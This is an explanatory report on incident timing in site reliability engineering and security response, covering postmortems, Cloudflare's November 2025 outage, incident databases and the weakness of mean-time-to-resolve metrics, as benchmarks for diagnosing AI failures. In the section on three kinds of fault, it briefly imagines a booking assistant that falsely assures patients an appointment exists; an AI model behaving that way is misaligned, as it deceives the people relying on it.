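# Software outages and security breaches as benchmarks for diagnosing AI incidents

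## The stages of an incident and what each clock measures

People who run large computer systems use *incident* to mean an event that disrupts a service, spoils its output or exposes its data. Two professions investigate incidents. Site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running large software services with engineering methods, developed at Google more than twenty years ago and deals mostly with outages. Security incident response, which dates from the 1980s, deals with break-ins. Both have recorded how long their work takes. AI developers have a much shorter record, so the older figures are a natural comparison when a chatbot or an automated agent misbehaves and regulators, users and the developer want an explanation within days.

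The practical question is what an investigator can establish one day, three days and two weeks after somebody notices a failure, which is roughly when some rules require reports. No single figure is enough to answer it, because noticing a failure, stopping it and finding its cause are separate stages, each timed by its own clock.

### One failure, several durations

An incident's onset is the moment a fault starts to have effects. Often nobody knows when that was until investigators work it out from logs, which are automatic records of computer activity. Detection happens when a person notices a problem or an automated monitor flags it. In triage, whoever is on duty judges how serious the problem is and how many colleagues to call in. Mitigation stops or reduces the harm. Diagnosis establishes, with evidence, what caused the failure. Finally, someone writes an account of the incident, which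 SRE practitioners call a postmortem.

Take an invented example, a clinic that lets patients book appointments online.

| When | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | A new version of the software goes live and starts rejecting some bookings with an error message | Onset |
| Monday 11:00 | An alarm on the error rate goes off | Detection |
| Monday 11:15 | The engineer on duty judges the problem serious and calls in two colleagues | Triage |
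| Monday 11:45 | The team restores Friday's version and the errors stop | Mitigation |
| Wednesday 16:00 | An engineer reproduces the error on a test machine and traces it to one line of code | Diagnosis |
| Tuesday of the next week, 09:00 | The team publishes its postmortem | Written report |

The clinic incident has several correct durations, depending on where the measurement starts and ends. Patients had trouble for two hours and 45 minutes. The clinic's monitoring detected the fault after two hours. Counting from the alarm, the engineers took 45 minutes to stop the errors and two days and five hours to explain them. A regulator who wanted the written account got it eight days after the fault began.

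Time to mitigate normally runs from onset to mitigation, which here gives two hours and 45 minutes, but some studies start the clock at detection, which gives 45 minutes for the same event. The estimated onset can also change. On Monday afternoon the team might well believe that the trouble began at 11:00, and find out only by searching the logs that it began at 09:00. In *Tales from the VOID*, a talk about a public database of incident reports, Nash (2022) argued that mean time to resolve, a figure many companies track, is unreliable.

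The same timeline shows roughly what a team can learn by when. One day after the alarm, the clinic's team knows which patients saw errors and that going back to the old version fixed the problem. It can infer that something in the new version caused the errors, but not what. After three days it knows the mechanism. After two weeks it has an account that colleagues have reviewed, with a list of repairs. This team was lucky that a single recent change had caused the fault and that it could undo that change.

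### Why mitigation often comes before diagnosis

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's guidance for its SRE teams, tells engineers facing a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause, though they tend to want the cause first. They may divert traffic away from a broken group of machines or switch off parts of the service to lighten the load. The chapter compares them to novice pilots, who learn that in an emergency they must fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot it. Responders should still save logs and other evidence as they go, because the investigation will need them.

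This order is possible because some remedies work without an explanation of the failure. Jennifer Mace, a Google engineer writing for O'Reilly, called them generic mitigations, meaning actions that help against many different outages and can be taken without understanding the current one. The most common is the rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version known to work. Rollbacks often succeed because of what Google's chapter describes as inertia. A working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a new configuration or a change in the kind of load it carries. Undoing the latest disturbance therefore has a fair chance of ending the failure, whatever the mechanism was.

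Mace compared two versions of the same outage. In one, the engineer on duty immediately applies a generic mitigation, which ends the harm to users, and the investigation continues in relative calm. In the other, the engineer investigates first, and users suffer until the perfect fix is ready. Mace favors the first version, arguing that building broad mitigations in advance is far easier than making people understand problems faster, and that teams should therefore judge themselves on time to mitigate, not time to fix. Similarly, Wang, Bansal and colleagues found in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* that Microsoft engineers mitigated most incidents caused by code or configuration bugs without repairing the code or configuration.

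SRE figures are therefore an awkward benchmark for diagnosis. The profession has worked hardest on time to mitigation, and a short time to mitigation may be very weak evidence that anyone understood the failure quickly.

Generic mitigations have limits, and Mace concedes that engineers need some diagnosis to choose the right one. If a bad release causes errors at one site, moving users to another site helps only until the release arrives there too. Rollbacks are also getting harder. In the Google white paper *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that when AI tools produce code quickly, dozens of other changes may follow the faulty one, and a rollback may remove security patches along with the bug. They recommend switches that disable one feature at a time, and small repairs that leave the other changes in place. A rollback across dozens of changes is also weaker evidence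 about the cause, because its success shows only that the fault was somewhere among them.

Diagnosis itself is slower because engineers have to rule out possible causes. Google's chapter describes it as a loop in which engineers form a hypothesis about the cause, test it against the logs or by changing the system in a controlled way, and repeat. Sometimes the obvious causes don't fit the evidence. In one case from the chapter, an application inside Google became far slower on a Saturday, days after the last release or configuration change, while other applications on the same infrastructure ran normally. The strongest proof of a cause is reproducing the failure at will. This can be impossible on live systems, because the failure may need a rare combination of conditions or the company may not accept more downtime. Engineers then have to settle for probable causes.

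### The postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to mitigate it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work that should stop it from happening again. Teams decide beforehand which events call for one, typically data loss, visible downtime beyond some threshold, and failures that the monitoring missed. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) includes an example postmortem for an imaginary Shakespeare search service. It starts with the date, authors and status, then gives a summary, the impact and the root causes.

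*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's later workbook, says one person should own the postmortem but everyone who took part in the incident should contribute, because a team writing alone easily overlooks something. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether it goes deep enough into the cause. The chapter presents as a model a postmortem that circulated less than a week after the incident closed, and criticises one that took four months, by which time people forget details. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, describes AI agents at Google that follow the communications during an incident and write a first draft. The publication date is still a poor estimate of the date of diagnosis, because a team may know the cause for days before the postmortem appears, or publish while parts of the cause remain uncertain.

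In good postmortems, which are blameless, investigators look for what went wrong in the system instead of accusing individuals. The practice comes from healthcare and aviation. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, by the engineer John Allspaw, explains that the online marketplace Etsy asks engineers whose actions contributed to a failure what they did and when, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. An engineer who fears punishment will leave out these details, which investigators need to understand the failure. In Allspaw's version, engineers are still accountable. Etsy expects the people who made the mistake to help design the repairs because they know it best.

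### One root cause or several contributing factors

Practitioners disagree about what a postmortem should look for. The traditional aim is to find a single root cause, often with the Five Whys, a method associated with Toyota in which investigators start from the outcome and keep asking why until they reach the event that started the failure. A single cause is appealing because it is simple to explain and fixing it seems to guarantee that the failure will not return.

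Cook, a physician who studied accidents, rejects the idea of a single root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that hazardous systems have many layers of defence, so a serious accident needs several small failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone. In his view, calling one of them the root cause reflects a social need for something to blame. Allspaw applied the argument to software in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), adding that managers want quick answers and engineers want an uncomfortable inquiry to end. Both pressures favour a cause that is too simple. Nash also complains in a talk that root cause analysis can leave people less willing to admit mistakes.

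An accident described in Google's workbook illustrates the critics' point. Google was retiring a rack of machines, and the automated process wiped the disks but failed at a later step. Engineers ran it again to find out why. By then the rack had no active machines left, so the process produced an empty list of machines to wipe, and a bug made the software treat the empty list as no restriction. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Weak limits on how many machines the automation could act on at once let the damage spread. The bug, the weak limits, the original failure and the decision to retry could each be called the root cause, because removing any one of them would have reduced the damage or prevented the accident.

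A reader commenting on Allspaw's post sensibly objected that the advice is abstract and mostly tells people what to avoid, while many companies have cruder problems, such as an important measurement that nobody watches. Allspaw answered that companies should begin by asking better questions about accidents, and he grants in the post that the Five Whys can get critical thinking started. Google's guidance takes a position between Allspaw's and that of people who look for a single root cause. It uses the phrase "contributing root cause(s)" and asks for the trigger separately. More recently, Google has moved closer to the critics of root cause analysis. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) asks what happens when a major outage occurs without any component failing, and discusses a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly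 could not find them.

The critics seem to be right about why complex systems fail, but their view is harder to use for timing a diagnosis, because investigators can always look for more contributing factors. Google spent several weeks after the disk accident auditing its automation, and a more determined team could have spent longer. A workable compromise is to stop the diagnosis clock when investigators can name the trigger and the mechanism and support both with evidence. The search for other contributing factors can, and usually should, continue after that.

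### When somebody caused the failure on purpose

A security breach has the same stages, but an adversary works against the investigation. Because intruders hide, the time between onset and detection matters more. This is called dwell time, and it counts the days from an intruder's first access to detection, not the investigation that follows. The equivalent of mitigation is containment, which means cutting off the intruder's access and stopping further damage.

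Containing a breach early is less obviously right than rolling back a bad release. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, tells responders to balance quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Some organisations steer the intruder into a sealed-off environment to watch them. Responders who move too fast may underestimate the breach. If they check only the machines they already know about, the intruder may remain on others indefinitely.

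Storing logs costs money, and organisations delete them on a schedule. If an intruder entered before the oldest surviving entry, even skilled investigators may never determine when the breach began, and any dwell time they report will be an estimate or a minimum.

Many victims also have to hire their investigators in the middle of the crisis. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with responders, insurers and lawyers, mainly about practice in the United States. A victim with insurance typically calls a hotline, where a law firm recommends a forensic company from the insurer's approved list and often hires it on the victim's behalf. The lawyers do this to keep the investigation confidential. Opponents in an American lawsuit can demand a company's documents, but legal privilege may shield an investigation that a lawyer directs. *Cyber Incident Response*, the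 law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommends this arrangement and suggests considering outside lawyers and investigators within hours of identifying a significant incident.

The interviews suggest that this protection slows the response, because lawyers add contractual and communication steps. Most of the lawyers interviewed discouraged formal reports or written lists of repairs, and some edited reports to obscure the root cause. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. Not every participant thought the system harmful. One pointed out that companies with contracts already in place can start working together in an emergency without negotiating first. Still, a breach may leave little record beyond its date of detection, whereas a company with an open culture of blameless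 postmortems may publish the cause of an outage.

### Three kinds of fault

How far either profession's experience carries over to AI depends on what has gone wrong.

- A **discrete fault** is a single defect or change that investigators can point to, reverse and show to have caused the failure, like the faulty line of code at the clinic.
- A **silent fault** is a discrete fault that yields wrong results without raising an error, as if the clinic's new version had accepted every booking and put some of them on the wrong day.
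- A **learned failure** is bad behaviour that comes from what a model learned in training and not from a defect in code, configuration or hardware, as when a booking assistant has picked up a habit of assuring patients that an appointment exists when it does not.

Detection is likely to be the slow stage for a silent fault, because the fault won't trigger an error-rate alarm. A learned failure may be obvious from the first complaint, and restoring an earlier model may stop it, but engineers can't trace it to a faulty line of code.

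## Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, diagnosed in about two hours

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages from machines near the visitor, blocks attacks and tries to distinguish people from automated programs. On 18 November 2025, most of the traffic through that network stopped. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on the monitoring company's measurements from outside Cloudflare's network, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services affected.

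Cloudflare published a postmortem the same evening (Krebs on Security, 2025). In the postmortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Prince (2025) called the failure the company's worst since 2019 and gave a timeline detailed enough to time most of the stages separately.

### The outage by the clock

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions on a database |
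| 11:28 | Customers' sites start returning errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate |
| 11:35 | Cloudflare opens an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services off the failing software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that a particular configuration file triggered the failure |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing that file and finish testing an older copy |
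| 14:30 | The older copy reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

The outage's start time is slightly uncertain. The text of Prince's postmortem gives 11:20, but the table at the end lists the first customer errors at 11:28. ThousandEyes saw errors from about 11:30, which fits the later time better. The choice of start time greatly affects the detection time but changes very little else.

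| Stage reached | From 11:28 | From 11:20 | From detection at 11:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 min | 11 min | – |
| Partial mitigation | 1 h 37 min | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 34 min |
| Confidence about the file | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 6 min |
| Main mitigation | 3 h 2 min | 3 h 10 min | 2 h 59 min |
| Full recovery | 5 h 38 min | 5 h 46 min | 5 h 35 min |

The diagnosis time depends on how much engineers had to know for the outage to count as diagnosed. At 13:37 they were confident about the file. Prince doesn't write that they had identified the module producing the errors until his entry for 14:24, so a stricter count from detection gives two hours and 53 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the search at two and a half hours and calls that unusually long. Prince gives no time for when engineers connected the bad file to the database change at 11:05, though they had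 clearly done so by the evening. "About two hours" is therefore the time engineers took to learn which file to replace. Knowing that was enough to end the outage. The complete explanation took somewhat longer, but less than a day.

Mitigation depended on diagnosis more than SRE guidance would suggest. Engineers tried generic measures early, such as redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts, but applied them to a service that was failing because of a fault elsewhere. The bypass at 13:05 helped before engineers fully understood the cause. The main repair, a rollback, had to wait until they knew what to roll back. Once they were confident that the file was the trigger, they needed another 53 minutes to restore most services.

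Some customers worked around the outage without waiting for Cloudflare to fix it. ThousandEyes saw organisations redirect visitors to their own servers from about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X did so at around 13:40. Its pages then loaded, though more slowly from distant places, and X didn't need to know what had gone wrong inside Cloudflare.

### How a permission change crashed the network

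The fault began in Bot Management, a product that scores every request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, or automated program. A machine-learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, listed in a configuration file. Because bot operators change their tactics often, Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to all the machines on its network.

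To build the file, a program queries a database for the names of the columns in a certain table. The database system keeps that table in two databases: "default", which users normally query, and "r0", which holds the underlying data. Before 18 November, the query returned only the columns in "default", because the list available to users left out the ones in "r0". The change at 11:05, part of work to make the database system safer and more reliable, made both sets visible. The query didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicates.

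The extra rows became extra features in the feature file. Cloudflare's core proxy, the software that handles each request passing through its network, reserves memory for the features and accepts at most 200. The model normally uses about 60. When the proxy received a file with more than 200, the limit check produced an error that the surrounding code couldn't handle, and the proxy crashed. Visitors saw an error page with a code in the 500s, which indicates a failure on the server's side.

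The postmortem doesn't fully explain how the number of features passed the limit of 200. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Elsewhere the postmortem describes the rows as "more than" doubling, which still doesn't account for the total. This gap hardly weakens the diagnosis, because restoring the old file ended the errors, but a postmortem written within hours may leave some details unsettled.

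The permission change worked as intended. It caused an outage only because the query relied on an old assumption and the proxy could not handle an oversized file. This resembles Cook's account of accidents, in which several small failures must combine. Accordingly, Prince's list of repairs included plans to check Cloudflare's own configuration files as carefully as customer input, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. For products that handle customer traffic, Cloudflare's teams now release configuration changes in steps and watch for signs of trouble, instead of sending them to the entire network at once.

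### The false leads

For the first hour and a half, Cloudflare's engineers concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, because its slow responses seemed to be causing the trouble elsewhere. But requests to Workers KV also passed through the core proxy, so it was failing for the same reason as everything else.

The errors also came and went. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually across the database machines, and the query ran every five minutes. It produced a bad file if it ran on a machine that had the change and a good one otherwise, and either file could spread across the network within minutes. ThousandEyes gives the example of a test that might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. An internal fault does not usually repair itself, and Prince writes that the pattern initially led the team to suspect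 an attack. Eventually every database machine had the change, so every new file was bad and the errors became constant.

The status page, where Cloudflare tells customers about outages, went down at about the same time, although it runs on another company's infrastructure and does not depend on Cloudflare's network. Some of the engineers took this coincidence as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Cloudflare had also seen a recent run of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic, and people in the internal incident chat worried that this was another.

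These suspicions were reasonable, because two systems with nothing in common had failed together and the company had good reason to expect attacks. The Pragmatic Engineer attributes the slow diagnosis to the suspected attack, which is plausible, though Prince doesn't record how many people pursued that theory or for how long. In hindsight, the flickering was also a clue, since errors that change every five minutes point to something that runs every five minutes. The gradual release made the symptoms harder to read, though gradual releases generally limit the damage from a bad change.

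### What made the diagnosis fast

Even with these detours, the engineers had several advantages that another investigation might lack. Cloudflare's count of server errors is normally very low, so the rise was obvious, and an automated test detected it within minutes. The error codes narrowed the search by showing that requests were reaching Cloudflare's machines and failing there. Outsiders could see this too, but not much more. At 14:30, as Cloudflare was sending out the good file, ThousandEyes published an update that located the problem in backend services but gave no cause. A regulator relying on outside measurements would have been in the same position.

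The first customer errors also came only 23 minutes after the change to database permissions, so an engineer working backwards through recent changes would have had few to consider. Prince doesn't describe how the team found the file, so how much this helped is partly a guess, but a later failure at Cloudflare supports it. In February 2026, a new cleanup program began withdrawing the internet routes to some customers' addresses ten minutes after its release. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that an engineer identified the program and stopped it 50 minutes after the damage began.

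The November team had an earlier version of the file that worked, which gave them both a repair and a way to test their explanation. If the file was the cause, loading an old copy should stop the errors, and it did. The flickering had in effect been the same test repeated several times, because the network recovered whenever a good file arrived and failed again after a bad one. In February, engineers had no such copy to restore quickly. The faulty program had deleted settings as well as withdrawing routes, and according to the timeline, full recovery came five hours and seven minutes after onset, more than four hours after the diagnosis.

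Fast testing also shortened the diagnosis. Machines on the network picked up a new file within minutes, and the error count showed whether it had worked. Prince reports that 47 minutes passed between engineers becoming confident that the file was the trigger and the end of the test, but he doesn't say how much of that time they spent preparing the old copy. Even if the test took all 47 minutes, an engineer could have rejected a wrong hypothesis and tried another within the hour. The same search would take equally capable people far longer if each explanation took days to test.

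Some large outages are diagnosed faster than Cloudflare's, and others may take much longer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, identified the source of its October 2025 outage in 50 minutes. Microsoft may have needed much longer when its email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world on 12 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a latent Windows defect made servers unresponsive when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved onto the same machines and North American use was at its peak. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Microsoft executive explaining that the usual rollback tools could not quickly remove the defect because it dated from July. Engineers began to roll out a repair at 07:20 UTC the next morning, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage*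 (2026), 15 hours after the official start time of 16:20 given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. They must have found the defect by then, so diagnosis took at most 15 hours and may have taken far less. Microsoft later changed part of its explanation. Its preliminary report, dated 15 November, attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, but the final report five days later attributed it to planned maintenance.

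### An ordinary fault beside a machine-learning model

Cloudflare's bad file fed a machine-learning model, but nothing the model had learned caused the failure, and engineers didn't have to examine or retrain it. Any program that reads a list with a fixed maximum length could have crashed in the same way. AI developers run a lot of ordinary software around their models, and Cloudflare's two hours is a fair benchmark for diagnosing obvious failures in that software after a recent change. It is a poor guide to how long they would need to explain something a model had learned.

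The same file also caused a fault that produced no errors. Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its proxy to a newer one. The newer version returned errors, but the older one kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many human visitors, while sites that ignored the score would have noticed nothing. Prince gives no separate time for when engineers found the wrong scores. Cloudflare could fix them along with the errors because the crashes on the newer proxy had already led engineers to the file. If all its customers had still been on the older proxy, Cloudflare might have first learned of the problem from a complaint by someone locked out of a website.

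## What large collections of outage records show

Cloudflare's two hours is a single result and may not be typical. Several groups have collected hundreds or thousands of incident records. These collections are fairly informative about how long outages last for customers, but much less informative about how long engineers take to find the cause, because few records include that time.

### Resolved as far as customers can tell

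The software company Verica launched the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) in 2021 to gather public incident reports in one place. It started with 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, going back to 2008, according to ITOps Times. A year later Verica counted nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies. Because the number of reports grew more than fivefold while the number of companies hardly changed, companies that publish often have more influence on the overall figures in later editions.

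The VOID, the database Nash started, accepts almost any public account of an incident. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists social media posts, status pages, blog posts, conference talks and news articles alongside full postmortems. Nash and her colleagues record an incident's duration if the report gives it or contains enough information to calculate it.

In the 2021 edition, companies had "externally" resolved more than half of the incidents in under two hours. By that standard, Cloudflare's outage, at about three hours to the main repair, was longer than most. "Externally" means that the trouble was over as far as outsiders could tell, and Nash warns in the slides that it may not be over inside the company. Engineers may still be relying on a temporary workaround, repairing damaged data or looking for the cause, as the invented clinic's engineers were for two days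 after the booking errors stopped.

Even the external duration is uncertain. According to Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, somebody has to decide when an incident started and stopped, and may never correct the first guess. Duration is also a poor guide to severity, since Verica found no correlation between the two in the 2022 edition.

Most VOID reports would not help measure how long a diagnosis took. Verica announced at the launch that only a quarter of them identified a root cause. Some of the others may discuss contributing factors instead, as Nash prefers, but a two-line status page notice may explain nothing.

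### Mean, median and percentile

Nash plotted the durations for each company separately, and every plot had the same skewed shape, with many short incidents and a few very long ones. In data like these, the mean can be several times the median.

Suppose a team investigated ten incidents, and diagnosis took 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 98 hours from detection. The mean is the total divided by ten. The median is the middle of the ordered list, and the 90th percentile is the time that nine of the ten incidents did not exceed.

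| Measure | All ten incidents | If the longest had taken 48 hours | If the longest is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 hours | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Median | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90th percentile | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

None of these ten investigations took close to the mean of 12 hours. Nine took 6 hours or less, and the other took 96. The mean is still right for some purposes, such as budgeting, because ten investigations at 12 hours each add up to the 120 hours that the team spent.

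A regulator setting a deadline instead needs to know how often engineers would have an answer by then. The median would be too short, because about half of all investigations would miss it. The 90th percentile is a more sensible starting point. In the example it is six hours, so the team would have met a six-hour deadline nine times out of ten. If missing the deadline carries a heavy penalty, the 95th or 99th percentile may be better.

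When the deadline is already fixed, it is simpler to calculate the share of incidents that met it. This team would have explained nine of its ten incidents within 24 hours, the same nine within 72 hours, and all ten within two weeks. Some operators set targets in this form. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of mitigating more than 80% of severe incidents within 30 minutes, although the company also has a target for the mean. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, used percentiles when data were sparse or had major outliers, and then studied the outliers separately.

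Estimating high percentiles takes more data than most teams have. In a random sample of ten incidents, there is a 60% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times) that none comes from the slowest 5%. A team would need 59 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those.

Unsolved incidents can also distort the mean. If the team never explained its tenth incident, that incident has no diagnosis time and is easy to leave out. The mean then falls from 12 hours to 2.4, so the team looks five times faster because it failed to explain an incident. Counting the unsolved incident as longer than all the others avoids this and leaves the median and the 90th percentile unchanged. GitLab's reported metrics include only incidents with a recorded resolution time. That is reasonable for outages, since nearly all of them end, but it would be a bad rule for diagnosis, because some failures are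 never explained.

### A real improvement that the mean misses

Companies use mean time to resolve or repair (MTTR) to judge whether they are getting better at handling incidents. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested whether MTTR can reliably show this, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times and counts the outcomes. The simulation used data from three companies and assumed that they had adopted a product that really did shorten incidents.

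Nash later ran the same kind of test on VOID data. In each run, Nash took two groups of incidents from one company, cut every duration in one group by 10%, and compared the two groups' mean durations. Since the improvement is built in, a good metric should show it nearly every time.

It did not. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes Davidovič's results, and Nash's slides give the sizes of the datasets.

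| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the full dataset | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

At two of the three companies, then, a manager who bought a product that worked would have had roughly a two-in-five chance of seeing MTTR rise. When Davidovič ran the simulation with no improvement, MTTR still became much shorter or much longer in many runs.

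A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that incidents last *m* minutes on average and that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely durations spread around the mean, is 2*m*, which is plausible for skewed data. The mean of *n* incidents then varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2*m*/√*n*. With 100 incidents in each group, that is 0.2*m* for the unchanged group and 0.18*m* for the group whose incidents are 10% shorter. The difference between the two means has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.18²) × *m*, or about 0.27*m*, which is nearly three times the real improvement of 0.1*m*. The improved group would therefore have the longer average about 35% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 2,000 incidents in each group.

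Nash found much the same with real data. Only one company in her test had results that clustered near the true 10%. It had thousands of incidents, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Nash pointed out that a company can only get more data for MTTR by having more incidents.

The problem may be worse than the calculation suggests. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on a software-failure blog, argues that incident durations follow a power law, a distribution in which extremely long incidents are rare but account for most of the total downtime. The post simulates durations from one such distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes, and averages them in monthly batches of 25. Although every batch came from the same distribution, the average was below five minutes in the first two months and about 12 in the third, then appeared to improve steadily for several months before rising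 sharply in month 12. This distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so even 2,000 incidents per group would not be enough. However, the post offers no evidence that real durations follow a power law, and invites companies to check their own.

Engineers who dislike MTTR often want to drop summary statistics altogether, not just the mean. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that both MTTR and raw incident counts produce spurious insights and perverse incentives. They are probably right when the aim is to judge a team's skill. For setting a deadline, a percentile or a share is still useful if the sample is large enough and the right time interval is measured. An AI developer with a dozen serious incidents a year could not use MTTR to show that its investigations had become faster, even if they had.

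### What delayed the engineers at Microsoft Teams

Public reports rarely explain why an incident took as long as it did. Internal records are better for this. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) draws on Microsoft's internal records of 152 high-severity incidents in Teams, its chat and meeting service, all with complete postmortems. Satarin's 2023 talk about the paper, also titled *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, sets out the numbers.

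Code bugs were the most common cause, at 27%, followed by failures in services that Teams depended on (16%) and infrastructure problems (16%). Monitoring worked properly in 52% of the incidents. In another 17%, the engineers had no monitor for the problem or were not collecting the data that a monitor would need.

A complex root cause was the main reason for slow mitigation in only 7% of incidents, or about 11 of the 152. In 30%, engineers already knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation, slow deployment or manual steps. Another 28% had no notable delay. In a further 28%, the reason was unclear, and some of those cases may have been hard to diagnose. So for severe outages at a large and experienced operator, finding the cause was often not the slowest part of the response.

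The study is less helpful on how many minutes each stage took. Wang and colleagues charted the average time to detect and the average time to mitigate incidents, broken down by cause. Incidents caused by code bugs and failed dependencies took markedly longer to detect and to mitigate. The charts have no separate average for diagnosis. The averages also come from small groups. Authentication failures, for example, made up under 5% of the sample, or seven incidents, so one very long incident could account for most of that group's average.

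Satarin's summary gives some support to Google's advice to mitigate first. Repairing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back the change. Engineers ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs by rolling back and 21% by correcting the configuration, which suggests that many of the bad settings were recent.

### Missing incidents and missing clocks

Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35% of the incidents they might have studied because the postmortem was incomplete. Since 152 incidents remained, they excluded around 80. Some teams may have been too busy to finish the postmortem. Others may have left it unfinished because nobody had worked out the cause, in which case the study makes diagnosis look easier than it was.

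Severity also affects which incidents enter a dataset. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) reports that Microsoft engineers often write postmortems for high-severity incidents, so a dataset built from postmortems contains few minor ones, and its results can differ considerably from those for all incidents. Ganatra and colleagues found that monitors had detected 96.7% of all incidents across 306 Microsoft services in 2022. In the Teams sample, detection had clearly gone well in barely half of the incidents. The two studies define success differently, but one would expect a lower rate in the Teams sample if problems that monitors miss have longer to become severe.

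Selecting only severe incidents can also exclude the longest ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that low-severity incidents in generative AI services stay open longest because they have little impact and engineers leave them for later.

The most famous outages are unrepresentative in the opposite way. In a talk published by InfoQ, a Microsoft speaker described the company's top severity level as outages that reach CNN and that people still talk about three years later. One example was the failure of Microsoft's global network for about an hour and 40 minutes in January 2023. Only one of the 152 Teams incidents was at that level. Most case studies, including Cloudflare's, cover outages this severe. A company can put many of its best engineers on such an outage at once, while an ordinary incident may get one person who also has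 other work.

Every collection of outage records omits faults that no customer complained about and no monitor flagged, because nobody knew to report them. The records therefore overrepresent the failures that are easiest to see.

The newest large analysis, *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), has the same gaps. Chu, Ilager and colleagues collected 3,087 public reports from the three biggest cloud providers and used language models to turn the text into structured data.

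| Provider | Period | Reports | Detailed root causes disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 2016–2022 | 774 | No |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 2019–2024 | 127 | Yes |
| Google (GCP) | 2016–2021 | 2,186 | No |

About 96% of the reports therefore come from providers that did not publish detailed causes. For each incident, the researchers extracted start and end times and details such as the service, location and symptoms, but not when the problem was detected or diagnosed. The VOID's list of recorded details does not include those times either. It does include the dates of the incident and the report. If the report explains the cause, diagnosis took no longer than the gap between those dates, but it may have taken much less time.

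Chu and colleagues checked the models against 460 reports that people had labelled by hand. On Google's reports, the best result was an exact match in 88% of cases for the end time but 65% for the start time. The same models got start times almost perfectly right on Azure's reports, so the way Google wrote its notices may explain part of the difficulty. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

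### AI tools for finding root causes

AI may make all of these historical times too long to use as benchmarks. If software can do in minutes what took an engineer hours in 2022, a developer has less excuse for taking a long time to explain an incident.

In early work presented in 2023, Microsoft researchers gave versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 the title and summary of an incident and asked for a likely root cause and a way to mitigate it. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers used more than 40,000 incidents and scored the answers by how closely the wording matched what engineers had recorded. Training GPT-3.5 further on Microsoft's own incidents raised the average score for root causes by 45.5%. More than 70% of the on-call engineers who rated the suggestions gave them at least three out of five for usefulness. The models did better on incidents reported by monitors than on those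 reported by customers, because the automated reports were more repetitive.

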